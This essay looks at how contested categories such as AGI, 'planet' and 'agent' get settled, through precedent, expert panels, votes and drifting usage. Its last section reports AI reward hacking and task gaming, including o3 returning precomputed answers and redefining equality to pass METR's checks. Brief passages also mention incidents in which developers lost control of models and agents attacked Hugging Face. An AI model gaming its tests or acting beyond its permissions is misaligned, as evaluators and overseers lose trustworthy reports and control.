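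The main disadvantage is that an invented example contains only the facts its author thought of. No company has argued that the optimiser's description leaves out something important, and no engineer has inspected the boiler. Real products are also rarely as simple. Software that saves fuel and also detects leaks resembles two examples that were classified differently, so the company has to decide which resemblance matters more. The Commission's guidelines also cannot bind a court, even in final form, so a company that relies on them still takes some risk.

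### What counts as an AI incident

Researchers also use earlier cases, often with less at stake. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, records harms involving AI systems so that developers can learn from them. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to one they already have, or doesn't belong in the database.

Their working definition of an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Several of these words broaden the definition. Because the harm need only be "alleged", editors don't have to wait for a court or a laboratory to confirm it. The AI system need only be "implicated", so it doesn't have to be the main cause. "Near harm" includes cases where a driver grabs the wheel just in time to keep a software-controlled car from hitting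 a pedestrian.

The original collection was intentionally broad, and the editors added finer categories as difficult cases accumulated. They call a harm that has not yet happened an "issue". If researchers showed that a sticker could make a car misread a stop sign, but nobody had crashed, that would be an issue and not an incident. A "variant" is so similar to a known incident in its causes, its harms and the system involved that a separate entry would add little. This category became useful with chatbots, because one model can give thousands of people similar bad advice.

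To recognise a variant, an editor has to compare the new report with a particular earlier entry, much as Levi described. The comparison can be hard. If a police force's face-recognition system leads to five wrongful arrests over two years, an editor could record one incident, because the system and its fault are the same, or five, because five people went to jail on different days. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds of harm have an ambiguous structure, however an incident is defined. Reports also often leave out technical details that an editor needs.

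The editors can be generous about what they include because an entry creates no legal duty. They also let other researchers apply their own classifications to the same records. A group at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, asks whether it can link the harm directly to the AI system's behaviour, a stricter test than whether the system was implicated. People who disagree about a case can therefore keep it in the database and filter it out of their own analysis. The Commission has no such option with ChatGPT, because it must decide whether the extra duties apply.

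The number of incidents depends on how the editors count them, so a chart of incidents per year may reflect changes in press coverage and editorial habits as well as changes in harm. If the five arrests became one entry in 2021 and a similar series became five entries in 2025, the chart would show an increase that never happened. Consistency with earlier decisions therefore matters, even though nobody enforces it.

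### How tightly early cases should bind

Precedent suits a new technology because it lets people decide one case at a time. The Commission had to decide only about one service whose features it could examine, without having to define search engines in general or say what it would do about Hermit. If the decision turns out badly, the Commission can depart from it in the next case for a stated reason.

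But the first case may be a poor one to generalise from. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006) that judges tend to treat the case in front of them as typical of the cases their rule will govern, when it may not be. ChatGPT was the first chatbot in its category because it had the most users. Its search function is prominent, and the published reasoning is about search. A companion app that rarely searches may pose more of the dangers that worry Schaldemose, but an official who starts from the ChatGPT case will first ask whether the app searches the web.

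The order of cases can change how the same system is classified. Suppose the Commission had first considered a small chatbot that could search the web but rarely did, and had excluded it because it wrote its own answers. Under that decision, "writes its own answers" would outweigh "takes queries on any subject" and "can search the web" combined. The Commission would later have had to exclude ChatGPT too, unless it found a new factor in favour of including it, such as people being able to make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine.

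The Commission could have avoided this by giving a narrower reason. If it had excluded the small chatbot because it both wrote its own answers and rarely searched, the decision would not have applied to ChatGPT, which searches often. Narrower reasons give companies less guidance because they apply to fewer future products. That drawback seems acceptable for the first few cases, when the people deciding them know least about what will come next. They can state broader reasons once they have seen more systems.

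## Expert panels and votes

Reasoning from precedent requires judging which similarities matter, and people who dislike the result can suspect the person judging of choosing similarities to suit themselves. Institutions often respond by giving the decision to a panel of experts. A panel needs a question, members, evidence, a voting rule and a consequence for the result. For example, a fund that supports research on "autonomous agents" might ask five computer scientists whether a scheduling assistant qualifies. It might give them a month of the assistant's logs and pay the grant if at least three vote yes. If the fund required four votes instead, the same opinions could lead to a refusal.

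The five scientists have to find out how often the assistant acts without asking its user, and choose how often it must do so to count as autonomous. In Putnam's terms, the first is a discovery and the second is a decision. Members should read more of the logs if they disagree about the facts, and discuss what the fund is for if they disagree about the boundary. A vote of three to two doesn't show which of these they disagreed about. Some panels, such as the working groups that helped the Open Source Initiative define open-source AI, do little except choose a boundary.

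### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have a panel decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

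The charter's definition works better in a mission statement than in a contract, because "most" work could mean most jobs, hours or wages, and the charter sets no standard for "highly autonomous". In 2023 the companies agreed on a financial test, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Somebody would still have had to judge whether a system could generate those profits before it had done so. Profit is also a poor measure of generality, since a narrow product might earn $100 billion and a very general one might not if competitors sold something similar.

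In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its exclusive licence until AGI, and until then its cloud service, Azure, would remain the only one through which software developers could connect to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI reasons to declare AGI early and Microsoft reasons to dispute the declaration, which is a good argument for asking outsiders to verify it.

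The companies described the consequences of a verdict in detail but said little about the panel. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, how they would vote or what definition they would apply. A panel applying the profit test would mostly have been finding facts about OpenAI's business. Under the charter's definition, it would also have had to decide what "most" means, in effect writing part of the contract.

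In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Commentators took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. Willison says this is his own inference, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the wording the same way, while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports it as fact. Neither company mentioned AGI or the panel in its announcement, but the terms they published remove most of what had depended on AGI. The revenue payments now have a fixed end date, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

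In April, the companies said nothing about two provisions from October. One governs Microsoft's access to research methods. The other limits the compute of models that Microsoft builds if it uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it. One or both may still apply, which would leave some reason to convene the panel. The clause has probably lost nearly all its commercial importance, but only the text of the contract would show whether the companies deleted it.

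### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created an expert panel whose rules and members are public. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 experts, mostly academics, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of a few closely associated countries, with no more than three from any one of these countries. A balance of nationalities may help people in different countries accept a boundary that the panel recommends, though it does little to help a panel find facts.

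The panel's main formal power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90 of the EU AI Act allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, whether or not it has passed the compute threshold.

An alert needs votes from a majority of all members, or 31 of 60, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The regulation also provides for a "silence procedure", which could change this if silence counts as consent, as it usually does in such procedures. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to close the matter or use its powers, for example by requesting documents or evaluating the model. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) points out that an alert can lead the Commission to designate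 the model as posing systemic risk.

The panel's members need only a reason to suspect, a low standard of proof, and the Commission makes the final decision. This division of labour seems sensible, because the experts know more about the models and the Commission is accountable for the legal duties that follow. But excluding people who work for AI companies also excludes many of those who know the newest models best. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

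Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full investigative powers. The Commission appointed the panel's members only two months before that year ended.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether the incidents had affected the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and a meeting on 23 November without mentioning a qualified alert. This suggests that the panel has sent none, though an alert could have gone unmentioned because alerts can contain confidential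 material. The panel's known work so far consists of gathering facts and planning.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

Borderline cases are a problem for forecasters because someone must eventually decide which predictions came true. If forecasters predict when AGI will arrive without agreeing on who will decide whether it has, they may still be arguing after the date has passed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, avoids this by asking about a vote. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

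The institute gave the panelists a demanding definition. An AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that a system had met this definition. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

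Nobody is likely to test an AI system in every occupation, so the vote is a practical substitute. But it requires panelists to forecast both what AI will be able to do and how quickly their colleagues will acknowledge it. A cautious majority could vote no for years after a system had met the definition. The panel will also probably have different members by 2050, if it still exists.

The definition of AGI varies even within the institute's post. A footnote describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that writes contracts better than 95 percent of lawyers, but not as well as the best one, could meet the main definition for that job but not the footnote's. A system that is useless in one small occupation fails the main definition but could still satisfy the footnote. Panelists who remember different versions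 might vote differently on the same system.

Questions about votes are also easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes and criticises the question, partly because even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. Readers can also mistake the expected share of votes for the probability of a majority. If everyone expects 60 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", they should be almost certain that "rapid" will win a majority. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

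### The vote on Pluto

In 2005, astronomers announced an object beyond Pluto, later named Eris, that appeared to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't. On 24 August 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) let all members present at its General Assembly in Prague vote on a definition of "planet".

Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it fails the last condition. The resolution put round objects like it in a new class, "dwarf planets". The voters in Prague were choosing where to draw the boundary of a category, and they could agree on Pluto's size and path while disagreeing about that choice.

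Only members present at the meeting could vote. According to The Space Review, an earlier assembly had taken the vote on scientific matters away from individual members, and this one restored it. Members voted by raising yellow ballots, and a majority of those voting was enough, as the IAU (2006) had announced beforehand.

More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the IAU's 2006 assembly, which voted on the definition of a planet, but the largest vote count published was 411 (IAU, 2006). The definition passed by such a wide margin that nobody counted the votes. A proposal to call the eight remaining planets "classical planets", which would have made it easier to regard dwarf planets as another kind of planet, received 91 votes and clearly lost. A resolution making Pluto the prototype of a new category passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. Members then rejected the name "plutonian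 objects" for that category by 186 votes to 183, a result that would have been reversed if two people had switched sides.

Critics attacked both the procedure and the definition. According to The Space Review, the IAU normally publishes resolutions months ahead, but it issued this draft only eight days before the vote and rewrote it during the assembly. A reader commenting on CSIRO's *Pluto's defining moment* claims that only four percent of IAU members voted, that most of them were not planetary scientists, that the vote broke the IAU's own rules, and that about as many planetary scientists signed a petition against the result within days. A comment is weak evidence, especially of rule-breaking, but few of the astronomers at the assembly voted, according to the IAU's own counts.

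Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, objected that Earth and Jupiter have not cleared their orbits either, since they share them with asteroids. Later in 2006, the astronomer Steven Soter responded by comparing each body's mass with the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Each of the eight planets is thousands of times heavier than the rest of its zone, while Pluto is lighter than the rest of its own. The members' definition therefore separated two very different groups, although the word "cleared" describes the difference poorly.

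Most of the result has lasted. Schoolbooks list eight planets, and "dwarf planet" is an ordinary term, even though Sky & Telescope's *Planets and Dwarf Planets* noted on the day of the vote that the IAU considered dwarf planets "not planets at all". The defeated name didn't return, and in 2008 the IAU chose "plutoid" instead, which few people use. Some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet in their own work. The vote settled the definition but not the borderline cases, and in a footnote the IAU promised a process for assigning those objects to the dwarf planets or to another category.

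### When the votes do not add up

A panel can run into a further problem when it applies a definition with several criteria. Suppose a system belongs in a category only if it is both general and autonomous, and three experts vote on a new system.

| | General? | Autonomous? | In the category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
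| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

When a category requires a system to be both general and autonomous, a majority of a panel may find the system general, a majority may find it autonomous, and a majority may deny that it is both, even though each expert's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The system is in the category if the chair asks for a vote on each criterion and combines the results, but not if she asks only for a vote on the classification. She can therefore decide the result by choosing the procedure.

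The OpenAI charter's definition of AGI requires both a high degree of autonomy and better performance than humans at most valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also has two criteria, one for performance and one for cost. If 40 of 100 panelists thought that a system met both criteria, 30 thought it met only the first and 30 only the second, each criterion would have 70 percent support. But the institute asks panelists whether AGI exists, so its answer would be no, by 60 votes to 40.

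Alternative criteria produce the reverse problem. Suppose 20 members of the EU panel suspect only that a model poses a concrete risk, another 20 suspect only that it meets the systemic-risk conditions, and the other 20 suspect neither. Only a third of the panel supports each ground for an alert, yet 40 members believe that an alert is justified. The regulation requires a majority to issue an alert but doesn't state whether that majority must agree on a ground. However, the alert must include reasons, and those 40 members would have trouble agreeing on them.

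Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority rule would not solve the problem in general. They showed that no rule meeting three conditions always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, and decide each statement only from the members' opinions on that statement, in the same way for every statement. Voting on the criteria and deriving the classification breaks the third condition, because the panel no longer decides the classification from members' opinions about it. That is usually reasonable if the panel has to give reasons, but B and C may then have to defend a conclusion they both reject.

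### When a majority is likely to be right

Panels still have a mathematical argument in their favour. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of people, n, vote independently, and each has the same probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

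M = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority vote becomes more accurate as a panel grows, if members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. If each member of a three-person panel is right 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, so the chance of that is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. This rises to about 75 percent with 11 members and about 98 percent with 101. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time, larger panels do worse, and the majority on a panel of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

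Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Sixty experts who all rely on one company's test report will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always make the same mistakes, they are no more reliable than one expert. This is partly why the EU panel's power to seek its own information is valuable.

The theorem also bears on the choice between the two procedures in the discursive dilemma. Suppose a system is both general and autonomous, and each member has a 70 percent chance of being right about each criterion, independently of the other. Each member then has only a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of recognising that the system meets both. If 101 members vote on the classification, the majority is right about 42 percent of the time, and adding members lowers that figure. If they vote on each criterion separately, they reach the right classification more than 99.9 percent of the time.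 In a small panel, however, voting on the criteria can be less accurate. If the system is general but not autonomous, three members who vote on the criteria wrongly include it about 17 percent of the time, against 11 percent if they vote on the classification.

These calculations don't support using a vote to decide where to put a boundary. They assume that each member has some chance of giving the correct answer, and that the answer is correct independently of the vote. If nothing determines how often an assistant must act alone to be "autonomous", there is no correct answer for members to give, and a larger panel doesn't help. The theorem also requires experts to do better than a coin toss. There is no reason to expect that even if a correct answer exists because, as some philosophers believe, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know.

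Experts could instead be asked a question that may have an answer, such as "Which definition of 'planet' will help astronomers most over the next 20 years?" Specialists might well do better than chance at it, but they would first have to agree on what counts as help. Someone who studies how planets form may care most about orbits, while someone who studies volcanoes on icy worlds may care more about whether a body is round.

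A vote on a boundary can still show what a profession prefers if the voters are representative of it. A vote by a random sample of 400 astronomers would usually come within about five percentage points of the result if all astronomers voted. But the 400 or so who voted in Prague were those who had travelled there and stayed until the last afternoon. The term "plutonian objects" lost by three votes, a margin too small for even a random sample of that size to show what astronomers in general thought of it.

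## How ordinary usage settles a classification

Most words change meaning without a vote like the one astronomers held in Prague to redefine "planet", and nobody can say afterwards when the change happened. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected "think" to change in this way, so that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

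This prediction is surprising because Turing opens the same paper by rejecting ordinary usage as a way to answer the question. If the normal use of "machine" and "think" decided whether machines can think, he wrote, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He proposed a conversational test instead. The two passages are compatible if a change in usage does not by itself settle whether machines can think. He expected both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" to change. People might start saying that machines think because they had learned something about machines, or only because they had begun to use the word more loosely, and a poll would not distinguish the two cases.

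Turing expected people to speak of machines thinking by 2000, which was too early. In 2000 people did say that a slow computer was "thinking", but mostly as a joke. By 2025 "thinking" was the name of a setting that makes the Qwen3 language models write longer answers. Ordinary speakers have moved in the same direction. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months. By their measure, the metaphors became 34 percent more human-like in that time. This supports the prediction only indirectly, since a person who compares AI to a friend has not said that it thinks.

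Another test of whether a word has become ordinary usage is whether people who reject it have to explain themselves. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that anyone can say that language models hallucinate and listeners will accept it as common knowledge. Someone who denies it sounds mistaken unless she first explains that she objects to the word. By this test, "hallucinate" has become ordinary usage. "Think" has only partly done so, because many people, including LaCroix and colleagues, still dispute in print that language models think.

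### How a new use becomes ordinary

LaCroix and colleagues found the AI sense of "hallucination" in work from the 1980s, decades before the 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI that popular accounts cite as its origin. A 1982 report on automatic summaries used the word for complete misreadings that a program produced with no sign of error. Image-processing researchers used it in the 1980s and 1990s for invented detail that was false but sometimes useful.

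Each of these writers needed a word for something new and borrowed "hallucinate" from a familiar case, a person who sees what isn't there. Readers understood it from the context, and some repeated it because it was shorter than a description. After enough repetition, new speakers learn the word from the new cases. Someone who first read it in a news story about chatbots can use it correctly without thinking of fever or drugs. The new use no longer depends on the resemblance and has become part of the word's meaning. This process, called usage drift, results from individual writers' word choices, without anyone deciding the change for English as a whole.

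### The order in which cases arrive

A new thing may resemble old cases in one respect and differ from them in another, so it matters which feature speakers notice first. The philosopher Mark Wilson showed this in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) with a story about islanders who had never seen an aeroplane. In Jackman's version (*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, 1999), the islanders apply the word "ave" to the birds on their island, where nothing else flies. They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive, and they have never had to choose between these beliefs.

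Suppose an islander called Edwin first sees a plane high in the sky. It flies, so he calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds that it is not alive, he concludes that some aves are not living things. If he had first seen the same plane on the ground, he would have decided it was not an ave because it was not alive, and on seeing it take off he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. "Ave" ends up meaning *flying thing* in the first case and *bird* in the second. In both cases, Edwin thinks he has learned a fact rather than changed the word's meaning.

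*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, a reply to Jackman and others, describes what Edwin might call the plane if he came across it on the ground. From a distance, the crashed plane could look like a newly built house. Up close, he finds that it has a hard shell and room for people but isn't made of wood, so he still calls it a house and gives up his belief that all houses are wooden. The same plane is an ave in one history and a house in the other, and his reasoning is sensible in both.

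Naturalists seem to have done something similar. Around 1820 they named a type of zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named Chapman's zebra, from what is now Zimbabwe. They discovered only afterwards that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and one gradually shades into the other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have called the whole species Grant's zebra.

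The order may have mattered for chatbots too. Most people probably first met a large language model as ChatGPT, which takes turns in a conversation and says "I". If they had first met it as a word processor feature that finishes sentences, they might have called it autocomplete and treated its ability to converse as a curious extra, though there is no way to test this. Order also affects precedent, but an official who regrets an early decision can reread the reasons for it and depart from them. Edwin can't do this because he recorded no reasons and doesn't know that he ever had a choice.

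### What earlier speakers meant

Jackman goes further and concludes from these cases that later usage can help determine what earlier speakers meant. If Edwin settles on *bird*, then a neighbour who relied on him for the word and died before the plane came also meant *bird*. Many philosophers already accept that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on her community and its past. She can refer to Thales, for example, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that began with him. Jackman sees no principled reason to include a community's past but leave out its future. He does not claim that the future causes anything in the past. A race on Friday can make a bet placed on Monday "the losing bet" without causing any change on Monday.

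He also says that later usage counts only if it settles the word's meaning in a way that was already open to the earlier speakers. A meaning was open to them if it keeps enough of their firm beliefs and no alternative keeps many more. English speakers once called both boys and girls "girls". The modern meaning was not open to them, so they were not mistaken when they called boys "girls".

Jessica Brown objected in 2000 that people do not defer to future usage. A naturalist in 1820 would have said that the truth of "Grant's zebra has striped feet" depended on zebras and on what he meant, whatever his successors might say. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, replies that people's willingness to defer depends on why usage changes. If he could see that scientists three years from now would no longer classify some substance as a protein,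 he would suspect that it wasn't one today. The word "zipper", however, spread from one brand to all such fasteners without any discovery about fasteners. Speakers have reason to defer when evidence drives the change, but not when habit or a successful brand does.

The reply works for proteins but is less convincing for zebras. Naturalists happened to reach Zimbabwe before the Zambezi, and it is hard to see how that accident makes one meaning better supported than the other. Wilson suggested instead that "ave" at first refers partly to birds and partly to flying things. "Some aves are tasty" is then true, because it is true on both readings. "All aves lay eggs" is true on only one, so it is neither true nor false until usage settles.

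The choice between these views could affect how people read an old law, such as the EU's definition of a search engine, which predates ChatGPT. On Jackman's view, a reader could apply today's usage to that definition only after showing that people call ChatGPT a search engine because of something they learned about it, not because of habit or advertising. On Wilson's view, the definition left the case open in 2022, which fits better with EU officials' hesitation three years later.

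### "Agentic AI"

People now apply the word "agent" to software. In everyday use, an agent pursues goals, can deliberate, and may deserve blame for what it does. Computer scientists have long used the word for something much simpler, a program that selects actions in response to its inputs. "Agentic AI", a phrase often credited to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, now describes products built around a language model. These products typically run in a loop. The model generates text, other software reads it and calls a tool such as a web browser, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until a stopping condition is met.

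LaCroix and colleagues argue that calling AI systems "agents" draws on both the technical and everyday senses of the word. Google writes that its agents "have a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt", which encourages the everyday reading. If a critic objects that the product has no intentions, the company can answer that "agent" is just a technical term. They call this strategic polysemy, in contrast to the innocent polysemy found in every natural language. They also coin "glosslighting" for using a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning while still being able to deny that meaning. Glosslighting doesn't require an intent to deceive, only that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that researchers, companies, journalists and investors all benefit from the more exciting reading.

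A more innocent explanation is that developers needed a short name for a new kind of product. LaCroix and colleagues suggest describing an agent as a "Model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy". This is accurate but too long for regular use in conversation. It also contains "memory", a word for a human ability that engineers borrowed in the 1940s and that could have misled outsiders in the same way. "Memory" spread because it was useful, and its misleading associations faded, so hardly anyone now thinks that a laptop remembers the way a person does.

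If "agent" spread because it is useful, people with nothing to sell should use the word too. Researchers in robotics and decision theory have long done so, as LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge. If it spread because of marketing, sellers should apply it to products that lack the relevant features, and there is evidence that they do. In June 2025 Gartner, a firm that advises technology buyers, estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that analysts can tell a real agent from a relabelled chatbot, which suggests that the word still has a meaning specific enough to be useful.

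The paper relies on examples, mostly company descriptions and headlines, so it cannot show how often readers are misled or how often speakers retreat to the technical sense. It also argues that the label is newer than the technology, since planning loops are decades old. That is a fair point about the mechanism, but ordinary speakers mostly classify a thing by what it does, as Edwin did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people needed a word for programs that can carry out a long plan nobody asked for.

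The noun therefore seems mostly harmless, but the adjective deserves more suspicion when a company uses it to sell something. The risk is greatest where the everyday sense affects who people blame. LaCroix and colleagues cite the headline "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?", and a reader who takes "agents" literally may not think first of the developer.

### The AI effect

The meaning of "intelligence" has repeatedly narrowed, while that of "agent" has been expanding. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Others call this the AI effect, meaning that once a program can do a task reliably, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. In 1961, for example, James Slagle's work at MIT on a program that solved first-year calculus integrals counted as artificial intelligence research. Ordinary algebra software now solves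 such integrals, and few students would call it intelligent.

Critics often describe the AI effect as moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is. A person who wants intelligence to remain uniquely human can always find a new requirement. But people may also change their standards because they have learned something about the task. Slagle's program searched for a solution by trial and error, much as a student does, but mathematicians later found systematic procedures that need far less guesswork. If integration takes less insight than people had assumed, it is reasonable to stop treating it as a sign of intelligence, just as people stopped calling whales fish when they learned more about them.

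When people stop calling a machine "intelligent", they may have learned something or just changed their standards. It is easier to tell which when someone has said in advance what a success would show, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3. Ordinary speakers almost never do this, so it is often impossible to tell in their case.

### Acceptance without a decision

Ordinary usage can settle a classification without anyone's approval. A word that spreads this way is already accepted, while a term chosen by a committee may never be. Few people use "plutoid", although the IAU approved it, whereas "hallucination" spread without any formal approval. Usage also settles thousands of small cases for which no one would convene a panel.

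Stopping a usage is equally hard. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He told them to use a meaningless label like G0034 instead and then see whether they could convince anyone that the program understood something. LaCroix and colleagues give similar advice half a century later, which suggests that McDermott's had little effect.

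Ordinary usage settles a classification on no particular date, which causes trouble when someone has to apply a word exactly. Suppose a contract from 2023 bars "AI agents" from a database, and a customer connects a chatbot that can browse the web. A judge might want to know whether people already called such chatbots agents when the parties signed, but people didn't start doing so on a specific day. Ordinary usage also comes without stated reasons, which makes the next case harder to classify. If people call a scheduling assistant an agent, they may do so because it acts without asking or because it uses other software. Their usage doesn't show what to call an assistant that does only one of these.

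Some speakers also have far more influence than others. A company that puts "agentic" on every product page supplies many of the examples its customers learn the word from, and companies have helped spread a looser use of "open source" in the same way. LaCroix and colleagues cite a 2025 marketing study by Tully, Longoni and Appel, which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might benefit from targeting them. Those customers are the least likely to notice when a company stretches a word. Expertise does not prevent drift, however, since the meanings of "alignment" and "reward hacking" have shifted among the researchers who use the terms every day.

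## What drifting alignment vocabulary costs research

"Reward hacking" originally meant a fault in how developers train AI systems. By 2025, many researchers used it for any cheating by a model on a task, whatever the cause. This drift can be harmless, since readers can often infer the intended meaning from context, but it harms research when someone uses evidence about one thing to draw a conclusion about another with the same name.

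### How "reward hacking" widened

In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour with a reward function and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used "reward hacking" for cases where a system finds an easy way to score highly while defeating the designer's purpose. For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by closing its eyes.

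Reward hacking was already a broad concept in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues listed six quite different sources of it. A cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, may exploit that poor measure by pouring bleach down the drain. A system that plays a board game might instead interfere with the measuring device by tampering with the sensor that counts its score. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discussed such interference separately as "reward tampering", one of several challenges. Their main term, "specification gaming", covers any behaviour that meets the literal objective without the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it flipped the red block upside down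 instead.

The Lego arm exploited the same reward that had trained it. A language model can also cheat on a task that a user or tester describes in words, even when nobody is using the result for training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many such cases, mostly involving OpenAI's model o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. On another task, it redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

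METR called all of this reward hacking, explaining in a footnote that it was following the common use of the term for any way models cheat on tasks. It also noted that the model gets no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. METR took the cheating as evidence that the model had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and had carried the behavior over to similar tasks.

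Not everyone uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense. In November 2025 the American standards agency NIST kept the term for the training problem and called the evaluation problem "cheating." But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies "reward hacking" to both.

### A bad reward without cheating, and cheating without a bad reward

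Researchers needed separate names for the two senses before they could ask how they were related. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls them "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming". In the first, training reinforces high-scoring behaviour that the developers would rather not have rewarded. In the second, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. A reader can often recognise task gaming from a transcript, but identifying misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing how the developers trained the model.

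A case at OpenAI shows how a bad reward can change a model's behavior without causing it to cheat. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to incentives in training. According to MIRI, the model that scored answers during training gave higher marks to those that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those answers, which strengthened the habit. A model that compares a software bug to a goblin is not cheating, and it may have fixed the bug correctly.

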